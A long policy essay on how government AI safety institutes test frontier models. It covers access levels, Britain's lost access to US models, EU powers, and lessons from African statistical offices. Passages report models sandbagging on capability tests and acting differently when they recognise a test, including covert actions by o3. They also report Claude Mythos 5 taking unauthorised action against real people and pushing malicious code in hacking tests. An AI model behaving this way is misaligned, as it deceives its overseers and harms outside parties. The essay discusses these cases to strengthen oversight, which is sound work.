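The IMF's comparison of 58% with 12% suggests a way to find out. An outside reviewer could ask an institute's testers, anonymously, whether each model they examined had important problems, and compare their answers with what the institute published. The reviewer could also compare the drafts sent to developers for comment with the final reports. Corrections of fact should make some reports harsher and others milder, so if nearly all the changes made reports milder, that would suggest that some were not corrections of fact.

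Another check would compare models that the institutes tested with the developer's help and models they tested without it, such as China's GLM-5.2. Experts would read the results with the names removed and rate how worrying they were. Comparing these ratings with the institutes' own descriptions would show whether the institutes described equally worrying results more gently when the developer had given them access. The comparison would need many models. It could also mislead, because Western institutes may have political reasons to be harsh about Chinese models, which would look the same as being gentle with American ones.

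Mistaken endorsement is easier to check for. Developers print outsiders' results in their system cards, where a hurried reader may take "AISI tested this model" to mean that AISI considered it safe. A researcher could collect news reports about each launch and count how many make that mistake. An institute could make it less likely by stating in the first paragraph of its report which version it tested, for how long, and whether it had reached any view on the release.

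Finally, a second score is most useful when someone can work out why it differs from the first. Suppose AISI finds that a model solves 31 of 40 hacking tasks and CAISI, using the same tasks, finds 23. A minister who sees only the totals will probably pick the more convenient one. If the two institutes share their settings, CAISI can change its own to match AISI's, one at a time. It might get 29 after raising the time limit from two hours per task to AISI's six. The time limit would then explain six of the eight tasks separating the scores, and the remaining difference of two in 40 could easily be luck. The institutes could publish all of this without revealing any secret tasks.

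## How much access do testers need, and who can withdraw it?

To work out why their scores differ, AISI and CAISI both need access to the model, and its developer decides how much access testers get and for how long. Governments can also restrict access. In September 2026, newspapers reported that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold new models from British testers, and no British law obliged the developers to share them.

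### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that testers, companies and officials could describe access in the same terms. The levels apply to tests of dangerous abilities and are separate from the similar-sounding AI Assurance Levels, which apply to audits of a whole company.

| Level | Access to the model | What the developer explains | Working days | Suitable for |
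|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs and written reasoning, from versions with and without safety training and filters | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, how well the filters work, general statements about its own test results | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also token probabilities, filter responses and further training on the testers' own data | Also how it ran its own tests, and the settings customers get | At least 20 | Significant jumps in ability |
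| AL3 | White-box: also the model's internal states and the filters themselves | Also a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

At AL1, testers can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. If it does something dangerous, they have shown that the model is capable of it. But they see only the model's answers to the questions they thought to ask, so Charnock and colleagues expect them to find little beyond obvious weaknesses.

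AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose a model from Larch, the invented developer, has a 1-in-1,000 chance of answering a harmful request. A tester who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, while a criminal who asks 10,000 times should get about ten answers. A tester who can read the probabilities could add up the probabilities of the ways a helpful answer usually begins, and find the 1-in-1,000 chance without waiting for the model to answer.

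Testers at AL2 can also train the model further. If it seems unable to plan an attack, they can train it on a few dozen examples of similar tasks. A large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability, because so few examples would rarely teach something so complex. If the testers used thousands of examples, the training itself might have taught the model the ability.

AL3 adds access to activations, which are the numbers inside the model as it works, and to gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the output. Testers can use both to search systematically for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour. Charnock and colleagues reported in January that no outside tester had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for these methods comes mostly from open-weight models. They thought developers could already offer AL2.

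The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as long enough for most tests. SecureBio had 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI supplied changed versions on the tenth day. The American framework allows at most 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, so a government that got the maximum would barely meet the EU standard. More time also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the testers never saw.

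Choosing an access level is harder than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues match deeper access to bigger jumps in ability, but testers are trying to find out how big the jump is. Somebody has to estimate it before testing starts, and for an unreleased model that will usually be the developer.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A model that breaks into a test network can break into others like it, unless it cheated or had seen the answers. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts, stopped too early or left a filter on. Deeper access helps mainly by ruling out these other explanations.

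Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials assess 200 models and that 100 of them can take over a company network. The incapable models always fail. Testers with AL1 access get 60 of the capable models to succeed, and testers with AL3 access get 95. At AL1, 140 models fail, and 40 of those (29%) are actually capable. At AL3, 105 fail, and only five (5%) are capable. A success shows that a model is capable at either access level, but a failure at AL3 is much stronger evidence that a model is incapable than a failure at AL1.

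Running the same test more often doesn't solve this. If a model fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 3%, but only with those prompts, tools and time limits. An obstacle that blocked the first attempt may have blocked the other 99.

Some models have also deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Suppose Larch's model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks when the instructions call them a security exercise, but only 20 when the instructions call them a crime. If the model never openly refuses, a tester who used only the second description would see what look like ordinary failures and underestimate its ability by a third.

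Government testers have particular reason to worry about this, because they ask models to do things that look objectionable, such as attacking a power company. They can check for it easily, even with black-box access, by describing the same task in several ways and comparing the scores.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can change how it behaves. It matters most in tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it will get a good result and may then behave badly in real use.

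The simplest evidence is in the written reasoning of several leading models, which have speculated that they were in a test. To find out whether this speculation affects behavior, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 considered whether this was a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Because the rate moved in the expected direction both times, the editing alone is unlikely to explain the changes.

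Testers can't do this with standard black-box access, which doesn't let them rewrite a model's reasoning. Models may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined activations in Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. With another tool, which translates activations into sentences, it found signs of awareness 16% of the time. White-box results therefore also depend on the tool, but both rates are far above what someone reading the model's reasoning would have found.

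Evaluation awareness has already made one result hard to interpret. After Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people in AISI's July hacking tests, AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined all nine runs involved. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If evaluation awareness explains it, the newer models might act as Mythos 5 did once they believe a situation is real.

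White-box access lets testers investigate whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic weakened the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. AISI could repeat its July scenario on a newer model while weakening the same kind of activity. It would also need to weaken some unrelated activity by the same amount for comparison, because interfering with a model can make it behave worse for reasons unconnected with tests.

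Apollo Research wants outside testers to have the model's full written reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. If a developer can suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants testers to be able to do so too. Apollo tests models for developers, so it would benefit from these rules.

It also recommends that testers assume evaluation awareness materially affects every black-box result. This seems too strong for bad results. In black-box tests, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time, and evaluation awareness doesn't make that finding less worrying. The argument is much stronger for good results, which a government would rely on to let a release go ahead.

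### Could testers see more without putting the model at risk?

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving testers more access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who can read token probabilities may be able to infer a model's size and parts of its design, and that white-box access might help someone recover the weights. A tester's notes on how to get past a model's filters would be useful to criminals. People who test for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

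The developers' own security is not very good either. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told *The Guardian* that a hostile state could get past AI companies' security and steal their models, according to Butcher. If he is right, a spy might not need to go through the testers, though every extra copy of the weights is another target.

The usual compromise is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and give testers tools to examine them remotely, with temporary accounts and a record of everything they do. Testers could also work at the company's offices, and Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive work. Charnock and colleagues argue that other industries already manage comparable risks with these measures, though setting them up takes staff time that companies may be short of.

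These arrangements suit a nonprofit better than a government that needs to keep its test questions secret. Testing in a secure government building protects the questions but creates another copy of the model's weights. Software could hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the government, but it is still too slow and awkward for large-scale use.

Apollo Research also proposes that outsiders should normally get whatever access the developer's own testers used. This should take little extra work, since the developer has already built the tools. But if Larch supplies a switch that suppresses evaluation awareness, testers have to trust that it works. They could partly check it by running tests in which the model usually writes that it suspects it is being tested. If those remarks continue with the switch on, the switch doesn't work, but if they stop, the model may still recognise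 the test without saying so.

### How Britain lost access to new American models

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it one would require legislation. For almost three years, companies' goodwill was enough for AISI to get access to models.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. By 9 September, the *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic hadn't given AISI the model before release, although it had given it to similar American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised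 to widen access in coordination with the US government.

On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

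If the official was right, the policy was probably older than the news reports. That would explain why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before they appeared. Butcher attributes Anthropic's decision to the White House, but the public record doesn't show when the request reached the company.

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days. AISI kept access to some models in that time, since it published results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

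The White House's reason has some merit. A model that finds flaws in software could be dangerous if misused, and a government may want to repair its own systems before anyone abroad gets the model. But AISI's tests are supposed to inform decisions about a release, and they can't do that if the review delays them until after the launch.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. The committee's MPs warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI access to new models before release. They also noted that American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

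Parliament could still require a test before a company sells a model in Britain. That would work well against a reluctant developer, but less well if the White House forbade the test, because an American company would then have to disobey its own government or give up its British customers. Britain got its access back through lobbying, and it might have needed to lobby even with a law.

### Export controls and unpublished rules

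The September request was the milder of the two methods Washington used in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, and they became available again on 1 July. Unlike a request, export controls have legal force, so a developer can't choose to share a model with AISI in spite of them.

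American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This probably helps explain why an order about foreigners affected Americans too, since Anthropic could hardly check every user's nationality. It also means that such an order might still apply to British officials invited to a company's offices in San Francisco.

About two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Executive Order 14409 had promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government, but according to *OpenAI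 Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI's executives told reporters that the process didn't exist yet.

Officials finished the process in August without publishing its terms. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the process covers only closed models and that it was unclear whether the White House would ever release the details. The government also began approving the lists of partners that get the strongest models early, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

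Neither the September request nor its reversal came with a published rule, so British officials don't know which models an American review covers, how long it can last or whether allies can test at the same time. Without published terms, AISI can't plan its work around a launch or complain that Washington has broken a promise.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require developers to hand over the documents the Act obliges them to keep and any other information needed to check their compliance. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information it received was insufficient, or to investigate a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

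For such an evaluation, the Commission can ask for access through an API (the connection through which software sends requests to a model) or by other appropriate technical means, including source code. An API alone might provide only black-box access. The wording allows much more, but a developer could dispute what counts as "appropriate".

A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larch's turnover were €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can also require Larch to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.

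Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. By early December 2026, the EU's courts had had little time to settle how far the Commission's powers reach. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Commission has used them, because the Act doesn't require it to announce its requests, and the replies are likely to contain trade secrets.

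These powers are a poor substitute for AISI's early access, even if the Commission uses them often. They mainly cover models on the EU market, and the Commission has to give reasons and consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation. An American export control could also block the Commission's access to a model. The Commission could then fine the developer or keep the model out of Europe, but it still couldn't test the model.

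### What the IMF could do about Argentina

A treaty obliges governments to report economic statistics internationally, but AI has no equivalent. Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement requires members to supply the data the Fund considers necessary, including national income and price indices. The IMF can punish members that don't comply. Czechoslovakia lost its membership in the 1950s after failing to provide data.

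Argentina supplied inflation figures, but they were wrong. In early 2007 the government replaced officials responsible for the consumer price index at the statistical office, and reported inflation soon fell well below what people saw in the shops. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarkets' websites in five Latin American countries. His figures roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina his rate was nearly three times the official one. Argentina's government fined private economists for publishing their own estimates.

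The IMF censured Argentina on 1 February 2013, six years after the interference began, and called on it to correct its price and GDP figures. This was its first censure of a member over inaccurate data. Argentina introduced a new price index in 2014, and the IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the statistics. The censure may have helped bring about the new index, but the change of government probably mattered more. Argentina had repaid its debt to the IMF in 2006, so the IMF had little else to threaten it with.

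An AI treaty with similar powers would face two additional problems. First, if a developer understated what an unreleased model could do, outsiders would have no public data to check the claim against. Cavallo, by contrast, could show that the official figures were wrong without anyone's permission because shops publish their prices. Second, the IMF's agreement excuses members from supplying details that would reveal the affairs of individual companies, whereas an AI treaty would exist almost entirely to obtain such details.

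### Models that developers never release

Most of these arrangements depend on a release. The American framework sets its timing by counting back from the day trusted partners get a model. The EU's AI Act excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market, and its introductory text suggests that a model used only inside a company can fall outside the rules if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights.

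A model can do harm without being released. The clearest case is the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A company might also use an unreleased model to speed up its research, or thieves might steal the weights. The MPs' committee lists weak controls on internal use among the ten gaps it identified.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the developers do these assessments themselves, and the law doesn't let the state test the models.

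Governments could require a test before a developer puts a model to serious internal use, for example before agents running on it can reach the internet. But internal use has no launch day. Suppose Larch trains a model for 12 weeks and its engineers try out a new version every week. Testing each version for 20 working days would take 48 weeks of testers' time. If testers began a new test only when the total computing power used for training had doubled, they might test the versions from weeks 3, 6 and 12. The first test would end in week 7, when the engineers would already be using a version trained with more than twice as much computing power as the one tested.

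Testers would therefore have to work during training, with standing access and permission to switch to a newer version when something looked wrong. They would also need Larch's computing records, because they would have no way to tell from outside the company that training had begun.

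## Can governments build testing capacity that lasts?

A government with a legal right to test every model would still need people who know how to do it, year after year. African governments have spent decades trying to build statistical capacity, meaning the staff, money, data sources and legal standing a statistical office needs to produce its own figures. Experts disagree about how well this has gone.

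### Tragedy or renaissance?

In 2011, economists were celebrating a fall in African poverty, from 59% of people in 1995 to 50% in 2005. Shantayanan Devarajan replied in the World Bank's *Africa’s statistical tragedy* that nobody could be sure poverty had fallen. Only 11 African countries had comparable poverty data for the same year. Researchers had to extrapolate Botswana's 2005 figure from one for 1993.

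Devarajan blamed weak offices, small budgets and scattered responsibilities, but thought the underlying cause was politics. Governments tended to hold back poverty results in election years and almost never released the raw survey data. He also blamed donors, including the World Bank, where he worked. They had agreed that all statistical work should follow each country's national plan, then ignored the plans because they needed numbers quickly for their own reports.

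Morten Jerven writes in *Why We Need to Invest in African Development Statistics* that African statistical offices grew a great deal in the late colonial period and just after independence, but the economic crisis of the 1970s badly damaged them. In the 1980s and 1990s, the IMF and the World Bank pressed governments to cut spending and paid little attention to the offices, which had to measure a growing informal economy with less money. The two lenders were promoting reforms to raise growth but had no reliable way to tell whether it had risen.

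Jerven's book *Poor Numbers* (2013) describes how this affected Zambia's national accounts division. When Jerven visited in 2007, the division had three employees, and nobody could explain how their predecessors had made the estimates a decade before. When he returned in 2010, one man was preparing the accounts alone and asked him, "What happens if I disappear?"

Many African statisticians were furious about the book. The UN commission UNECA cancelled a talk by Jerven in 2013. According to Taylor's *Have Morten Jerven and Pali Lehohla made up over ‘Poor Numbers’?* (2014), Jerven says UNECA told him that Pali Lehohla, the head of South Africa's statistical office, had threatened to withdraw his country's delegates. The following February, Lehohla invited Jerven to a conference in Botswana, where the audience argued with him for more than three hours. Lehohla now agreed with Jerven's presentation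 but complained that the book left out a decade of improvement. Ben Kiregyera, who had run UNECA's statistics centre, accused Jerven of sensationalism and of failing to consult senior African statisticians, according to UNECA's *Facts and fiction of Africa's Statistics Narrative* (2014). Jerven told Taylor that younger statisticians had told him afterwards that the problems were real, including political pressure to produce certain numbers.

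Lehohla made his case more fully in *African statistics have come of age*, an interview with Tafirenyika (2015). He said African countries had adopted a common charter for statistics, begun reviewing one another's work and greatly improved their population censuses. He admitted that few countries surveyed employment every year and that governments had neglected statistics.

The African Development Bank also thought the critics had gone too far. It concluded from its 2013 survey that the situation with GDP was "not nearly as bad as has recently been suggested". But nearly a fifth of the countries that replied hadn't surveyed their industry since 2000, and even fewer regularly surveyed farming. A year later, the bank's chief economist said that 30% of Africa's GDP was not being measured properly, according to How We Made It In Africa's *‘30% of GDP in Africa not being measured properly'*.

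The two sides were partly talking about different statistics. Lehohla was right about censuses. More than 80% of African countries held one between 2005 and 2014, and almost every country in the bank's survey had recently carried out a household survey. Jerven was right about the farm and factory data used to calculate GDP. They still disagreed about whether the gains would last. Lehohla pointed to the new charter and laws, while Jerven thought governments and donors often ignored such agreements.

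### How offices lose capacity

In the Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), a working group of African statisticians and foreign researchers tried to explain why progress was so slow. The group reported that donors provided 36% of the statistical office's budget in Kenya and 54% in Tanzania, while Ethiopia and Malawi planned to get more than 80% from them. Government funding was not dependable either. Nigeria's national databank received less than half of what it asked for in every year from 1999 to 2003, and nothing in two of those years. A Nigerian planning document raised the problem of what an office should do when it gets half the money for a survey, since it can't conduct half a survey.

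Donors usually pay for a particular survey and not for salaries, but they do pay staff a daily allowance for fieldwork. Suppose a statistician earns $400 a month and a donor's health survey pays $40 a day in the field. Fifteen days of fieldwork would earn her $600 on top of her salary, while the same time spent updating the national accounts would earn her nothing extra. This gives her good reason to choose the health survey and her director good reason to look for another donor. Jerven says that many offices therefore work as a "data-collection agency for hire".

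Donors also like surveys that allow comparisons between countries, while governments need figures for each district and comparisons over time. In Tanzania, some donors wanted a standard questionnaire that would have ended a series of poverty figures going back almost 20 years. The two sides eventually agreed to keep both the questionnaire and the series.

Trained staff often leave. Zambia's statistical plan reported that the most skilled staff left for institutions that paid better. Central banks are among these institutions, and Jerven contrasts their new high-rise buildings with the run-down statistical offices in the same cities.

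Finally, politicians may not want good figures. O. A. Ladimeji (2018), a harsh critic of Morton Jerven's *Poor Numbers*, argues that the lack of money is a symptom of this. Governments that provide few services don't dare tax their people, he writes, and a government that doesn't tax people has little use for data about them. This would explain why statistical offices grew when new states were building schools and hospitals, and shrank when spending fell. It doesn't explain why governments fight over some figures. Nigeria uses its census to divide up oil revenue, and the 2006 count led to violent protests and allegations of fraud.

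The working group wanted to protect offices from such pressure by making them independent of ministries. In 2010, only 12 of the African Union's 54 members had an autonomous office. Legal independence probably helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an office to do well. Ethiopia was one of the 12, but IMF staff later refused to believe its growth figures. South Africa's office has one of the best reputations on the continent, even though it wasn't among the 12.

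### What the scores show

The World Bank's first index of statistical capacity, begun in 2004, scored each country out of 100 on 25 criteria covering methods, data sources and how often figures were published. Writers on African statistics have quoted a rise in Africa's average from 58.2 in 2004 to 61.4 in 2019. The World Bank's series for sub-Saharan Africa, reproduced in IndexMundi's *África al sur del Sahara*, is lower in both years, at 55.6 and 58.9, perhaps because it covers fewer countries. Both averages rose about three points in 15 years, but by 2020 the sub-Saharan score had fallen to 57.2, losing half of its gain.

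The index had serious faults. Dang, Pullinger and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical performance indicators and index*, point out that it ignored employment and business surveys. It also showed the capacity of Cameroon and Sudan rising by about 24% in a single year, which is hard to believe because capacity depends on training people.

The World Bank replaced it with an index of 51 indicators in five groups, covering how people use data, how easily they can get it, which statistics a country produces, which surveys and records it has, and its laws, methods and finances. Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 54 in 2020, with scores ranging from 29.5 for South Sudan to 77.3 for South Africa. The average of 54 isn't comparable with the 57.2 from the older measure.

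The World Bank's *New Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) data release* (2025) reports that the new index rose worldwide from 2016 until the pandemic and has hardly moved since. Between 2016 and 2024, the score for making data available rose by 25%, while the score for surveys and other sources rose by only 3%. The overall score is an average of five groups, so a country can improve it without collecting any new data. If better websites raise one group's score by 20 points and a missed census lowers another's by 5, the overall score still rises by three points.

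Neither index measures whether the figures are right. Senegal recently came first in Africa with 81.4 points, a result its statistical agency credited to reforms and modern equipment, according to APA News' *Senegal ranks 1 in Africa for statistical capacity*. Yet an audit had found that Senegal's previous government understated the public debt by about a quarter of GDP. The agency may well deserve its score, since the finance ministry is mainly responsible for debt figures. But a lender who looked only at the score would have missed the understated debt.

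The indices also don't distinguish between surveys that a country funds and runs itself and surveys that depend on foreign money. Dang and colleagues wanted to know which countries could continue their surveys if their donors left. Two years later, donors did leave many countries.

### What happened when the money stopped

The Demographic and Health Surveys programme, funded mainly by the United States, had supported more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. Interviewers visited homes and asked about births, deaths, vaccinations and violence. In some countries this was the only nationally representative survey of the population, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. bne IntelliNews' *USAID funding cuts have disrupted crucial Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025) reports that the Trump administration cancelled the programme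 in early 2025, along with much other foreign aid, which disrupted surveys in 23 countries.

A UN group then asked statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries about their budgets. Of the 22 in sub-Saharan Africa that replied, 19 had lost funding since January, as had all 11 that replied from low-income countries. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, reports that the cuts affected 181 surveys in total. Offices cancelled about one in six of these and delayed about three in ten. Only about half the offices replied, and those that had lost funding may have been more likely to reply, so the true share with cuts could be lower.

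Of the offices that lost funding, 80% lost some that came through international organisations, and 71% lost some from their own governments. Replacing donor funding with government funding would therefore not have protected most of them.

Emergency funding can keep an old survey going without paying for updates to it. The Gates Foundation has helped revive the surveys, and the programme has money for at least three years, but its managers had to stop revising the questionnaire, work they had begun at the end of 2024.

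When surveys lapse, economists rely on estimates. The World Bank used Nigeria's 2018 poverty survey to project a rate of 34.8% for 2022. Prinsloo and Stacy (2026) report in *Data for Development* that a new survey put the rate at 41.8%. The difference is about 15 million people.

### Two offices that improved

South Africa is the clearest case of lasting improvement in official statistics. Lehohla, a former head of the national statistical office, says that the apartheid government cared about a few economic indicators, such as consumer prices, and left most other statistics in poor condition. After 1994, the office learned from UN bodies and foreign colleagues, paid for training and created a university chair. Lehohla ran it for 17 years, longer than most heads of statistics get. South Africa's large tax base also let it pay for most of this itself. Even so, budget cuts later left many posts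 empty, and in 2020 the council that oversees official statistics threatened to resign over the cuts.

Burkina Faso is much poorer, so its progress may be a more useful example for other countries. Its score rose strongly between 2016 and 2024, despite two military coups in 2022, and is now far higher than expected for its income. According to the World Bank, its statistical institute used the national plan to improve data infrastructure and standards and to make figures easier to get.

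### What the AI institutes have

The UK's AISI is the best-funded government tester, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In June 2023, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce that became AISI, the responsible department employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher. Hogarth had an initial £100 million and reported to the prime minister. He and his successors hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, Jade Leung from OpenAI and Christopher Summerfield from Oxford, among others.

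AISI could not match these people's market pay, but it could pay much more than the civil service normally does. Its 2025 job advertisements offered £65,000 to £145,000, and a special allowance for technical talent made up more than half of the top salary. AISI also offered work on unreleased models from several companies, which no single developer could offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among AISI's main successes, but they don't give figures for how long staff stay.

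CAISI in the US has much less money. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for it under its earlier name, about a ninth of AISI's budget. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. In March that year, *The Washington Post* reported leaks, mould and power cuts in the buildings of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. These conditions are similar to those in several of the statistical offices Jerven describes. But CAISI can do more than its own budget would allow, because it can borrow experts from other agencies.

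The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million and had more than 125 staff by 2025. Many are lawyers, policy officers and administrators, so its headcount isn't comparable with AISI's. The office has hired technical specialists on contracts with basic pay starting at roughly €4,000 a month. In 2025 it also offered about €9 million to outside organisations to help test for dangerous abilities.

Developers spend far more than AISI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing power in 2024, about 80 times AISI's yearly budget. AISI has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, the largest of which, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 AI chips. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 in one data centre by 2025. Developers have often advertised US research jobs at $300,000 or more, not including shares.

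Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so government testers don't need to match what developers spend on it. Ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap in pay is more serious, because AISI and the developers want to hire the same few hundred people.

### Do the same problems threaten AI testing?

Governments fund AISI and CAISI as institutions, so they can pay salaries and build tests between model launches. But they depend on developers for models much as statistical offices depend on donors for survey money. When the White House interrupted AISI's access in September 2026, some of its planned work presumably had to wait. The damage was smaller than when a statistical office loses a survey's sponsor, because AISI kept its staff and could still test models it already had. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business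 also help fund the Alignment Project, through which AISI pays for outside research. This money doesn't pay for AISI's tests, but the experience of statistical offices whose donors took over their agendas suggests limiting it.

An institute could still end up doing nothing but testing developers' models if their launches filled its calendar. Suppose each pre-release test needs ten people for four weeks and companies offer 25 models a year. That makes 1,000 person-weeks of work. An institute with 100 testers, each working 45 weeks a year, has 4,500 person-weeks and can spend the other 3,500 on new tests and research. An institute with 20 testers has only 900, so it would have to turn models away even if it did nothing else. With no time left to update them, its tests would go out of date, as the household questionnaire is now doing. This is a bigger danger for CAISI than for AISI. Either could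 reduce it by reserving a fixed share of staff time for new tests, even in a month with three launches.

AI institutes are already losing trained staff. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Irving has left AISI too. Two departures are not a trend, and people who move to a developer may improve its own testing. AISI is also better protected than Zambia's office was against losing knowledge when staff leave, because it publishes much of its software and some of its methods. It can't publish secret tests, so at least two people should always understand each one. The share of testers who leave each year would be a better guide to AISI's future than the number it employs.

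Political pressure is harder to judge. Both countries renamed their institutes in 2025 to stress security or standards instead of safety, and the British government said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, but they may also want particular results. A minister who is seeking an agreement with a company may not welcome a report that its model is dangerous. On the day Britain announced AISI's new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

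AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office are all part of a ministry or, in the EU's case, the Commission. Britain's national statistical office, by contrast, has answered since 2008 to an independent board that reports to Parliament. Parliament could give AISI a similar board, with the right to publish results without a minister's approval. The African record suggests that this would help only if AISI also had a secure budget, because the government could still cut its funding.

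### Countries without a developer or a large institute

Most countries have no frontier developer and no equivalent of AISI. Their officials still have to decide whether to let a chatbot give medical advice in public clinics, and to assess whether criminals could use a new model to defraud people who keep their savings on their phones. They can answer some of these questions without anyone's permission.

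Shared software is the cheapest help. AISI's Inspect is free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers already use it. Suppose Nigerian officials want to know whether a model is as safe in Hausa as in English. They could write 500 harmful requests in English, have native speakers translate them, and give the model both sets. If it refuses 95% of the English requests and 80% of the Hausa ones, the gap is far too large to be chance. Hausa speakers should grade at least a sample of the answers, because AI graders are less reliable in languages with little training data.

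This test requires only an ordinary account, or a copy of the weights if the model is open-weight. Nigeria would be better placed to run it than AISI, because it has speakers of the relevant languages and knows which frauds are common. But Nigeria would learn only about models that have already been released.

Computing costs need not stop a small country from testing frontier AI. According to Dang and colleagues, a household consumption survey costs between $800,000 and $5 million. AISI estimated that a run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network costs $46, so $800,000 would pay for about 17,000 runs. Qualified people would be much harder to find than the money, and a country that hired only one would be in the same position as Zambia in 2010.

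Countries can also work together on testing. Ten members, including Britain, the US and the European Commission, launched an international network of AI institutes in November 2024. Kenya was the only African member. In 2025 the members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Both models were open-weight, so no member had to ask a developer for access. The network, renamed in December 2025 to stress measurement, is therefore well suited to testing released models in many languages and checking whether different institutes get the same result.

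It is much less useful for unreleased models. AISI gets those under its own arrangements with developers, and Kenya can't assume that those arrangements allow AISI to share a model or even its full test results. What Kenya learned would depend on the developer, AISI and, after the events of September, the White House.

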